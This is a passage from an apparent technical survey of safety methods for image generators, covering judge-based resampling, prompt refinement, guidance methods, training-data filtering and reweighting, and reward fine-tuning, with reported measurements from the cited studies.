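This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of harm and of a wrong verdict, regardless of the prompt or earlier attempts. In practice, some prompts are much more likely than others to produce harmful images. In an extreme case, one prompt in five might always produce them and the rest never. Retrying a bad prompt would then only give the judge more chances to make a mistake. With unlimited retries, a harmful image would eventually pass for every bad prompt, after 12.5 attempts on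 average, so 20% of delivered images would be harmful. With a limit of three attempts, 4.4% of requests would end in a harmful image, nearly three times the rate with blocking alone.

Real prompts fall between these cases. On their set of risky prompts, Schramowski and colleagues estimated that the worst of any 25 prompts would have 96% of its images flagged, compared with 39% across the whole set. The judge's mistakes also repeat from one attempt to the next. If it always rejects classical nudes, someone who asks for one will never get a picture, however many attempts the provider pays for.

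Resampling works poorly when the judge is weak and harm is common. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) found this in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, using a model that generates pictures of tench, a type of fish. Its training photographs mostly showed anglers holding their catch, and 68.6% of its images contained a human face. The team wanted to avoid faces, so they trained a judge on 20 labelled images and kept only samples that scored above 0.5. Only 28.2% of samples passed, and 32.0% of those still had faces. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 reduced the share with faces only to 29.8%. The figures for the lower cut-off imply that the judge passed about 13% of the images with faces and rejected about 39% of those without.

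### Revising the prompt after seeing the image

Another option is to change the prompt before the generator runs. Wu and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite risky prompts, rewarding rewrites whose images looked harmless and still matched the original prompt. After training, the rewriter receives only text, so it can't detect when a harmless-sounding prompt has produced a harmful image, or when a risky-sounding prompt has produced a harmless one.

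*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the text-only rewriter with a vision-language model. The generator makes an image from the user's prompt, and the model either keeps the image or writes a new prompt for the generator. This repeats until the model keeps an image or reaches a limit, which was three revisions in the main tests. At each step the model receives the original prompt and the latest image. Leaving out earlier attempts greatly reduced the computation needed for training.

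To train this refiner, the team generated images from 3,390 of Schramowski and colleagues' risky prompts and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decide whether to keep each image or rewrite its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 3 billion weights, to imitate those decisions. They then trained it further to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(q,i') - R(q,i) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\text{keep}]\bigr]$$

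Here $q$ is the user's prompt, $i$ the current picture and $i'$ the next one. The reward $R$ adds a harmlessness score from the Q16 classifier to a weighted score for how well the picture matches $q$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $\mathbf{1}[\text{keep}]$ is 1 if the refiner keeps the picture and 0 otherwise. Keeping a picture makes $i'$ the same as $i$, so the two rewards cancel and leave the bonus $\alpha$, which the team set at 0.3. The refiner therefore learns to stop when the expected gain in reward from another revision is less than 0.3.

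The team tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 300 of the risky prompts and a smaller set of template prompts, which combine a fixed sentence with phrases likely to produce harmful images. The table shows the share of images flagged by Q16 combined with NudeNet, and the share flagged by MultiHeaded, which the team didn't use in training.

| Method | Risky prompts, Q16 or NudeNet | Risky prompts, MultiHeaded | Template prompts, Q16 or NudeNet | Template prompts, MultiHeaded |
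|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 49% | 25% | 72% | 74% |
| Text-only rewriting | 24% | 13% | 26% | 26% |
| One revision with images | 18% | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| Up to three revisions | 13% | 11% | 18% | 20% |

Rewriting that looks at the images roughly halves the share of risky prompts' images flagged by Q16, compared with text-only rewriting. The share flagged by MultiHeaded falls only from 13% to 11%. Both rewriters were trained on Q16's scores, so those scores overstate how well both work, probably more so for the newer one. The advantage on template prompts holds up better.

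The refiner also changes pictures that don't need it. The first judge passed 51% of the images before any revision, but the refiner kept the first picture only 8% of the time. After three chances to stop, it had kept a picture in only 15% of cases. By these figures, it used about 3.7 images per request, close to the maximum of four. A larger version of the refiner, with 7 billion weights, kept a picture in 89% of cases and used about two images per request. Slightly more of its pictures were flagged (16%), but they matched the original prompts better, with a BLIP matching score of 0.239 after three revisions, compared with 0.212 for the small refiner and 0.230 for text-only rewriting.

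Prompt revision doesn't require access to the generator's internals, so a developer can use it with a closed model. Jeon and colleagues show examples with DALL·E 3 but give no measured rates for it.

### Safe latent diffusion, which has no judge

Steering the sampler gives finer control than changing the prompt. In safe latent diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues describe unwanted content with a fixed list of words, such as "hate", "violence", "nudity" and "cruelty", and steer every image away from it. The method does not evaluate the resulting images, but later methods build on it and use it as a baseline.

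With the notation of classifier-free guidance, and $c_S$ for the encoded list of unwanted content, the sampler uses

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t) + g\Bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \mu\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The last bracket is the guidance towards the unwanted content. The weight $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is set separately for each number in the image's internal representation. It is zero wherever the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unwanted content by at least a chosen threshold, so the sampler does not steer those parts of the image. In three of the four recommended settings, steering begins only after 7 to 15 of about 50 steps, when the sampler has largely settled the composition. A momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

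The four settings reduced the share of flagged images from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. Putting the same words in an ordinary negative prompt (a description that replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance) gave 18%. Schramowski and colleagues think most of the remaining 9% are false alarms. But even at the strongest setting, the worst of 25 prompts would still have had 60% of its images flagged. Wu and colleagues measured 18% for the strongest setting on their 300 prompts, twice the original figure, so results from different test sets aren't interchangeable.

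Steering also changed how the pictures looked. The medium setting tended to add a bikini to a nude figure, and the stronger settings added more clothing. On 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, the FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 14.4 without steering to 18.8 at the strongest setting. In a user study, participants rated the steered image's quality as equal to or better than the original's about 63% of the time and preferred the original the other 37%. Schramowski and colleagues interpret this as a slight preference for steered images, but the 63% includes ties.

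### DALL·E 3's guided second attempt

OpenAI made steering depend on a verdict. It wanted to stop harmless prompts, such as one about a picnic in the park, from producing racy pictures. The remedy works as follows:

1. DALL·E 3 draws a picture, and OpenAI's racy-image classifier scores it.
2. If the classifier flags the picture, the system submits the same prompt again with a special setting switched on.
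3. This setting adds classifier guidance to the sampling process, and the same classifier now steers the new picture away from racy content.
4. The classifier scores the second picture too, since OpenAI applies it to every output, and the system may block the picture.

Most users never trigger the second attempt, so their pictures are unaffected and require no extra computation. OpenAI says that in borderline cases it nudges the picture towards a more appropriate one. OpenAI does not explain how a classifier trained on finished pictures handles the noisy ones produced during sampling.

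OpenAI reports that the tendency to produce racy or borderline images "dropped to 0.7%" on a set of prompts designed to provoke them. It gives no starting rate alongside that figure, so readers can't tell how large the drop was. The figure also describes the whole launch version, which had filtered training data, prompt rewriting and other safeguards, so guidance may account for only part of the drop. OpenAI scored its internal evaluations with output classifiers. If it used the racy-image classifier here, the 0.7% leaves out racy images that the classifier can't recognise.

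### Steering with a few minutes of human feedback

A judge for steering needn't take long to build if the unwanted feature is simple. In the censored sampling of Yoon and colleagues, a person labels a small batch of generated images as acceptable or not, and the team trains a small network to estimate the probability $r(x)$ that an image $x$ is acceptable. If the generator produces images with probability $p(x)$, the aim is to sample from

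$$p_{\text{censor}}(x) \propto p(x)\,r(x)^{\omega}$$

At $\omega = 1$, this is what a provider would get by drawing images and accepting each with probability $r(x)$. Guidance is meant to produce the same result without discarding images. Larger values of $\omega$ make the guidance stricter, and the team used $\omega = 4$ for Stable Diffusion.

To avoid the problem with noisy images, the network can score a prediction of the final picture instead. Suppose the noisy image is a mixture $x_t = \sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}\,x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon$ of the clean picture $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$. The generator already estimates the noise, so rearranging gives an estimate of the clean picture:

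$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)}{\sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}}$$

The judge scores $\hat{x}_0$, the predicted final image, and the sampler uses the gradient of that score with respect to $x_t$, the current noisy image, to steer generation. Early in sampling, $\hat{x}_0$ is an average of many possible images, so it has little detail for the judge to score. The prediction becomes more reliable as the noise decreases.

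The table shows the results on five tasks. People judged the final images, so these rates don't depend on the network that steered them.

| Unwanted feature | Before | After | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s with a crossbar | 11.9% | 0.42% | under 2 minutes |
| Watermarks on church photographs | 11.4% | 0.76% | about 3 minutes |
| Human faces in pictures of tench | 68.6% | 1.0% | at most 3 minutes |
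| Visibly broken pictures of bedrooms | 12.6% | 1.36% | about 15 minutes |
| Stray text in "A photo of a human" | 23.7% | 1.24% | at most 5 minutes |

For the tench, the team trained the judge in rounds and left the generator's weights unchanged. They labelled ten bad and ten good images, trained the judge, sampled again with steering, and labelled another 20 of the new images. The remaining faces were useful training examples because the judge had failed to prevent them. Three rounds reduced the share of images with faces to 2.2%, compared with 6.8% when the team collected the same number of labels all at once. Extra sampling steps that strengthen the guidance reduced it to 1.0%.

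Steering also worked better than rejection sampling. With the first round's judge, 17.8% of steered tench images had faces, compared with about 30% of the images that rejection sampling accepted. A likely reason is that rejection sampling accepts any image that scores even slightly above the cut-off, while steering keeps pushing the score higher.

When bad images were rare, collecting a new batch of them each round took too much labelling. The team instead trained five scoring models on the same bad images and different random selections of good ones, then multiplied their scores so that one low score was enough to steer generation away from a bad image.

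None of these tasks involves harmful content. Watermarks and crossbars are easy to define, and each judge handled only one kind of picture. Hateful imagery takes many forms, and people disagree about what counts as hateful. Harmful images may also be too rare to collect easily. If 0.5% of images are harmful, a reviewer would have to look at about 6,000 random samples to find 30, the number of bad images the team used for watermarks. Even in these tests, checking the result took thousands of labels. The team judged variety by eye, so the table doesn't show how much variety steering removed.

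### Steering the text embedding

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also score the predicted final picture, but they adjust the text embedding instead of the image. The embedding is the encoded prompt, $c$ in the formulas above. At each chosen step, the method predicts the final picture, gives it a safety score $S$, and moves the embedding in the direction that raises the score:

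$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\,S\bigl(\hat{x}_0(x_t,c)\bigr)$$

The number $\rho$ sets the size of the move. The sampler then takes its next step with the new embedding. To save time, the method leaves the embedding unchanged during the first and last steps and whenever the predicted picture already looks safe enough.

The team argues for steering the embedding because safety scores are rarely true probabilities. A score may rank pictures correctly but exaggerate the differences between them, and pushing the image directly along such a score can produce pictures the generator would otherwise rarely produce. If the embedding is changed instead, the image still depends on what the generator has learned about plausible pictures. On 3,000 captions of everyday scenes, direct steering with the same kind of score worsened the FID from 23.2 to 26.9, while steering the embedding improved it to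 22.0. Steering the embedding slightly reduced the match between pictures and captions, from 32.0 to 31.1 on a scale where higher is better.

The safety score for nudity came from NudeNet, and the score for violence measured how closely a picture resembled a short list of violent words. The team tested the method on 295 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts that other researchers had written to get past safeguards. The baselines included safe latent diffusion, SAFREE, which filters unsafe meanings out of the embedding without using any picture, and DUO, which changes the generator's weights. DUO was the strongest baseline on nudity but did less well on violence, which takes more varied forms. The new method balanced safety and similarity to the original picture better than the baselines for both nudity and violence.

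The next table gives the team's measurements of speed and memory on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for two settings of the new method. Similarity compares each picture with the one the unsteered generator produces from the same prompt, and 1 means identical.

| Method | Images judged safe | Similarity | Seconds per four images | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8% | | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| Safe latent diffusion | 76% | 0.65 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
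| SAFREE | 36% | 0.73 | 23.2 | 13.6 |
| Embedding guidance, light | 79% | 0.90 | 23.9 | 45.4 |
| Embedding guidance, heavy | 92% | 0.84 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

The light setting takes about as long as the other methods, but it needs more than three times the memory because the method computes gradients back through the generator. Storing numbers at half precision cut memory use to 22.8 GB with little effect on safety.

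Newer generators were harder to correct. At the strongest settings reported, 20% to 30% of their images from adversarial violence prompts were still violent. The share of safe images rose from 11% to 70% for FLUX, from 4% to 77% for Stable Diffusion XL, and from 2% to 80% for LCM, a fast generator that needs only four steps. However, similarity for LCM was only 0.48.

### Cost, delay and drift from the request

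Steering every picture slows generation for every user to fix a problem that affects few of them. Making a second, guided attempt only when a picture is flagged adds much less time on average. If the judge flags 1% of pictures and a guided attempt takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, average generation time rises by only 1.5%. Users whose pictures are flagged wait 2.5 times as long, which is still better than getting no picture.

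It's harder to measure whether a corrected picture is still what the user asked for. Jeon and colleagues compare each picture with the original prompt, but a safe picture should match a harmful prompt less closely. Similarity to the unsteered picture has the same flaw, because removing a wound or a naked body lowers it. It would be fairer to test the method on ordinary prompts, as Na and colleagues did with their captions, and count how often it changes a picture that was already acceptable.

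Prompt revision can also add things the user didn't ask for. When OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite prompts to describe people more specifically, early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. A user who sees only the final picture may not realise that the system changed the request. Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses their method to state openly which content it suppresses, and the same advice makes sense for the other methods.

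### Using one classifier to guide and to approve

On its second attempt, DALL·E 3 uses the same classifier to steer the picture and to check it. Guidance can produce harmful pictures that the classifier scores as harmless, so a harmless score is weaker evidence of safety for a guided picture than for an unguided one.

Suppose guidance leaves 100 of 1,000 second attempts harmful. A classifier that still catches 92% of harmful images would miss 8 of them. But if guidance steered those 100 toward images that the classifier wrongly scores as safe, the classifier could miss all of them, and the provider's own figures would show no problem.

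The evidence on how often this happens is mixed but fairly encouraging. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, people confirmed that steering had removed the unwanted features. Na and colleagues had used NudeNet both to steer and to evaluate, so they repeated the nudity evaluation with a separate classifier from Falcons.ai. The rates changed somewhat, but their method kept its lead. The prompt refiner, by contrast, lost most of its lead on risky prompts when it was evaluated by a different judge from the one that had supplied its reward.

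A provider can reduce the risk by using a different classifier to approve guided images, preferably one trained on different data. It should also have people check a random sample of the approved images, because both classifiers can miss the same harmful ones.

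## Changing the training data of the next model

A developer who is about to train a new image generator can change its training data instead of correcting its pictures one at a time. Samples from an existing model can show which changes the data needs. Each round of changes takes a lot of compute, because testing them means training another model.

The best-documented example is DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022. The model is now outdated, but in a post about the training data, OpenAI explained what it removed, what problems this caused and how it tried to fix them.

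### The filtered and unfiltered GLIDE models

OpenAI used active learning to help build classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data. To test them, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered dataset. When asked for explicit or graphic pictures, the model trained on filtered data generally produced less of that content, though OpenAI doesn't say how much less.

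The comparison also showed that filtering had a side effect on gender balance. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suggested that the original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may themselves have been biased. Either would cause the filter to remove more images of women.

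OpenAI checked the filters' effect by counting words in the captions, which provided a separate measure because the filters judged only the images. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

By these numbers, "woman" became only about 9% rarer relative to "man", which seems too small a change to turn a mixed set of chief executives into an almost entirely male one. Perhaps the filter removed more images of women in some contexts than in others, or the sampler exaggerated an existing majority. Either way, counting single words could miss much of the problem. A developer should also count combinations of words, such as "woman" with the names of occupations, and look at samples from both models.

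### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training, which it illustrated with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of each, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. That leaves 100 cats and 50 dogs, so the model would probably draw too many cats. Multiplying the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by 2 for each dog photograph restores the balance, much as if the photograph appeared twice.

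In a real dataset nobody knows in advance which kinds of image need more weight. OpenAI therefore adapted a method from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, which uses a classifier to work out the weights. Let $p_u(x)$ be the probability of drawing image $x$ from the unfiltered dataset and $p_f(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the filtered one. The developer wants the average loss $\ell(x)$ over the unfiltered dataset, but trains on samples from the filtered one. Multiplying each loss by the ratio of the two probabilities makes up for the difference:

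$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_f}\left[\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

To estimate the ratio, the developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of images from the two datasets and has it predict which dataset each image came from. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives

$$P(u\mid x) = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_u(x)+p_f(x)}$$

and the probability of "filtered", $P(f\mid x)$, is one minus this. Dividing one by the other gives the weight:

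$$w(x) = \frac{P(u\mid x)}{P(f\mid x)} = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Dogs make up half the unfiltered photographs and a third of the filtered ones, so their weight is 1.5. Cats make up half the unfiltered photographs and two-thirds of the filtered ones, so their weight is 0.75. Each photograph of a dog therefore counts twice as much as one of a cat, as in OpenAI's simpler calculation.

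The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. Suppose the filter keeps 95% of the dataset, and the classifier learns exactly which images the filter removes. Each surviving image is more common in the filtered dataset by the same factor of 1/0.95, so they all get a weight of 0.95 and the balance of the dataset doesn't change. A weaker classifier can recognise a broad category, such as photographs of women, but can't identify which of them the filter would remove, so it gives the surviving photographs extra weight to make up for the missing ones. OpenAI used a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on top of a small CLIP model.

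The formula also assumes that any image in the unfiltered dataset could appear in the filtered one. A safety filter breaks that assumption by design, because it removes some images entirely. Reweighting can't bring those images back, but it can restore the balance between broad categories.

Choi and colleagues recommend checking that the classifier's probabilities are accurate on images it hasn't trained on. Errors matter most at high probabilities, because a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9 and 0.95 gives 19. Large weights can also make training unstable by letting a few images dominate a batch. If that happens, Choi and colleagues suggest normalising the weights within each batch.

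After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples the company had found. OpenAI then counted the caption words again, multiplying each occurrence by its image's weight. The reductions of 14% and 6% became a 1% reduction and a 1% increase. OpenAI's post first gives the 14% for "woman" and the 6% for "man", but later names "man" first while keeping the figures in the same order, so it is unclear which word became slightly less frequent and which slightly more. Both ended up close to their original frequency.

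Reweighting corrects only the skew that the filter introduced. The unfiltered model already drew more male chief executives than female ones, and OpenAI aimed to match that model, not to produce an even split. Reweighting may also partly undo the filter, because it gives the most weight to the images that most resemble the removed ones, and some of these may be borderline sexual pictures that narrowly passed the filter. OpenAI doesn't report how often the reweighted model drew explicit images, so a developer who uses the method should retest for explicit images as well as for bias.

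### Searching for copied images

OpenAI ran a second loop on the same training data. Predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which is a problem for copyright, and also for privacy if the dataset includes photographs of people.

OpenAI measured how often this happened by generating images from 50,000 prompts in the training dataset and ranking them by similarity to the corresponding training images. Staff then inspected the closest matches and found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%. Nearly all were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates elsewhere in the dataset. For example, the dataset might contain the same clock face showing one, two, and three o'clock.

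The obvious remedy was to keep only one image from each group of near-duplicates. Comparing every image with every other would have meant hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI first sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and searched only within each cluster. On a small subset of the data, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those whose images had fallen into different clusters. Searching within five different clusterings raised the figure to 97%. If the clusters are about equal in size, five clusterings need about one two-hundredth as many comparisons as checking every pair.

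Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, and OpenAI worried that this would hurt quality. It trained two models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated one. Human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on deduplicated data. OpenAI then repeated the original search with the same kind of prompts and found no copies. It also compared each of the 50,000 generated images with the entire training dataset, in case the model was copying an image that belonged to a different prompt, and again found none.

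That is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model never copies. Even with no cases in 50,000 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 0.006%, at 95% confidence. The search could also find only resemblances that its similarity measure detects.

The two loops may also interfere with each other. Giving an image a weight of 4 has roughly the same effect as repeating it four times, and OpenAI linked repetition to copying, so the search for copies is best run after any reweighting.

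How much deduplication removes depends on the dataset and on what counts as a duplicate. Deduplication removed only about 0.5% of the data for Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, a more recent generator, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025).

### Looser filters, and filters that exclude people

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important kinds, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more images to train on. It was also meant to reduce the bias against generating women, who were overrepresented among the images that the sexual-content filter removed. The new filters removed fewer images of women, whereas reweighting compensates for their removal.

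OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of this change. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, the people it pictured tended to look white, young and female, so women were no longer underrepresented overall, although some occupations may still have been skewed. Looser filters also leave more suggestive images in the training data, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this contributed to DALL·E 3's unrequested racy pictures, a problem it noticed most with images of women.

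Filters unrelated to safety can also exclude people. Many developers use CLIP to discard web images whose captions don't seem to match them. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited this practice on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building datasets. The audit kept the 30% of pairs that CLIP rated as the best match, as earlier projects had done, and compared pass rates across groups of people.

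Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, well above the overall rate. The team also ran face-analysis software on a sample of images and studied about 11,000 that contained a single face. The software classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented.

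The results by race don't fit that description. When the team used CLIP's own representation of the same faces to group them by race, images in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often. The White group made up about two-thirds of the total. Software assigned these groups, often wrongly. The team also cautions that CLIP may not cause all the differences, since some groups' images may appear more often on websites with well-written captions.

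The dataset had already been filtered for sexual content, but the filter missed some of it. The team found 211 samples with sexually explicit text among the roughly 400,000 whose source websites it could categorise. A developer who filters data should therefore measure which groups the filter removes and look for harmful material it leaves behind.

### How far filtering can go

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, report the measurements missing from the GLIDE comparison. They trained the same 1.2-billion-weight generator on datasets of about 8 million images, varying the share that was unsafe. They then tested each model on 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. The table shows how many of the resulting images the classifier LlavaGuard labeled unsafe.

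| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering clearly helped with adversarial prompts, but even the model trained without any flagged images produced many unsafe pictures. On harmless prompts, filtering made no measurable difference. That test couldn't detect a small effect, though, because it used 1,000 prompts and only about 1% of the outputs were flagged as unsafe. The team attributes those flags to classifier noise.

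The remaining unsafe pictures could have come from training images that LlavaGuard missed. To check, the team removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged and retrained the generator. Across all 10,000 prompts, the share of unsafe pictures fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. The team concludes that the generator can combine things it learned from harmless images into something harmful. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe meanings, lowered the share to 9.6%.

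The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the dataset had 8 million images and 26.2% when it had 1 million. Filtering also worked better for nudity and sexual content, which rose and fell with the unsafe share of the training data, than for hate and self-harm, which showed no significant correlation with it. Image classifiers also detect hate poorly, which is a second reason not to rely on data filtering for it.

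Later training can undo part of the gain. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the cleanest model on a small set of attractive images, all of which the four classifiers had labeled safe, the unsafe share of its outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the models that had started with unsafe data, but by a smaller margin. Developers should measure harm again after each stage of training, even when the new data is harmless.

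The safety filter had no measurable effect on image quality in these tests, but other filters can lower it. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two training runs of an image generator, one of which used an additional filter based on general criteria such as the shape of the image. That filter lowered overall quality and reduced the score for drawing legible text from 0.52 to 0.12, and the developers left it out. An average quality score might have hidden much of the loss in legible text, so it's worth testing individual skills before adopting a filter.

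### Keeping generated images out

People post generated pictures on the web, where developers collect training data. Unless someone removes these pictures, they can end up in the next model's training set without anyone having judged or chosen them.

Several developers now try to remove all AI-generated images from their training data. Meituan's team reports in the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) that even a small share of these images gave its generator's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture and limited how realistic later training could make them. It built a detector to remove them from the main stages of training and allowed only hand-picked synthetic images during fine-tuning. For HunyuanImage 3.0, Tencent's team used a detector and also discarded every image from sources with a high proportion of AI-generated ones. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) explains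 that detectors that judge one image at a time miss some generated images in heavily contaminated sources, and lists several other generators whose developers use such detectors.

Generated images can be useful training data. Friedrich and colleagues trained their main models entirely on them, and a model trained on filtered images from the web produced more unsafe pictures (23.1%) than the comparable model trained on synthetic ones. The developer needs to know which images are synthetic before deciding whether to use them.

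Provenance marks can identify some generated images more reliably than a detector that guesses from appearance. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the two kinds the company uses. C2PA metadata is a signed record attached to the image file, which can show where the image came from, how it was made or edited, and who signed the record. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the pixels. OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to generated images since 2024 and announced in May 2026 that it would also add SynthID.

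Uploading an image, resizing it, changing its format or taking a screenshot can remove the metadata. The watermark survives more of these changes but carries less information, and some alterations can remove it too. A missing watermark or missing metadata therefore doesn't show that a person made the image. OpenAI's verification tool gives no result either way when it finds neither. At launch, the tool recognised only content from OpenAI. Since July 2026, developers have been able to run the check through an API, which makes it practical to build into a data pipeline.

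Suppose a developer collects a million images, of which 100,000 are AI-generated, and the marks identify 40% of those. Removing them leaves 60,000 generated images among 960,000, so the generated share falls only from 10% to about 6%. The marks help exclude known outputs, but the developer still needs a detector and checks on whole sources to find the rest. The developer also needs safety classifiers to identify harmful images, since none of these methods does that.

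OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 doesn't establish whether the company trains new image models on the outputs of old ones. According to OpenAI, the training data includes public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The company filters this data and uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful content. The card presents C2PA and SynthID as ways to show people where an image came from, and doesn't mention using them to filter training data.

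## Fine-tuning on outputs that a judge has ranked or scored

Developers can also correct an existing generator by training it further on judgements of its own pictures, which costs far less than training a new one. They can fine-tune it on the pictures a judge accepted, or train it on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces pictures, each picture is scored, and the generator becomes more likely to produce pictures like the ones that scored well. Many projects use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, so developers can undo the correction by removing the extra weights.

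### Training on accepted pictures

Fine-tuning on accepted pictures needs only a sampler, a judge and the ordinary training code:

1. Draw several pictures for each prompt.
2. Have the judge score them, and keep the ones that pass or only the best one.
3. Fine-tune the generator on the kept pictures and their prompts, with the same noise-prediction loss as in the original training.
4. Sample from the new model and repeat if necessary.

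El Ghazouali, Gucciardi and Michelucci (2024), in *Class-Conditional Self-Reward Mechanism for Improved Text-to-Image Models*, used this procedure to improve quality, not safety. They generated ten pictures for each of 200 prompts about elephants and giraffes. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answered ten questions about each picture, such as whether the lighting looked realistic, and each answer could add or remove a point. An object detector then picked the high-scoring picture in which it recognised the animal most confidently. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the selected pictures.

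If the generator draws image $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the judge accepts it with probability $a(x)$, a model that learned the distribution of accepted images perfectly would draw $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,a(x)$. Resampling until an image passes gives the same distribution, but the fine-tuned model wouldn't have to discard any images. In the earlier resampling example, where 20% of samples were harmful, about 2.2% of the fine-tuned model's images would be harmful.

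Real models may fall well short of this, because accepted pictures are mostly the kind the generator already draws and rejected ones aren't used in training. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared several methods for making pictures match their prompts. Raters saw pictures from four models for 300 prompts and chose the best match. They chose the model fine-tuned on preferred pictures 11% of the time and the original model 14.7% of the time. A variant that multiplies each picture's training loss by its score was chosen 18.7% of the time, and the team's own method, which also learns from rejected pictures, 55.7%. Results for reducing harm may differ, but these are a reason to measure the improvement before relying on accepted pictures alone.

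If the developer keeps every picture that passes the judge, the prompts that most often produce harmful pictures will supply the fewest training examples. The developer can avoid this by keeping the same number of pictures for each prompt.

### Reward and penalty

The other methods start from a reward $r(x,c)$, a number that is higher when picture $x$ is a better response to prompt $c$. If training did nothing but raise the average reward for harmlessness, the generator could draw the same meadow for every prompt. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

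$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\bigl[r(x,c)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_0(x\mid c)}\right]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the original (reference) model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models generate every image with the same probability, and it grows as the model in training generates more images that the original would rarely generate.

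The best possible solution is the original distribution, reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_0(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $c$ add up to 1. Substituting $p^*$ into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the model in training, and the KL divergence can't be negative, so the objective is largest when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

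Suppose a developer generates 1,000 pictures of a woman on holiday. 100 are explicit, and the judge flags 90 of those. The other 900 are acceptable, but the judge wrongly flags the 90 that show swimwear. The reward is 1 for an unflagged picture and 0 for a flagged one. At the optimum, the probability of each flagged picture relative to an unflagged one is multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$.

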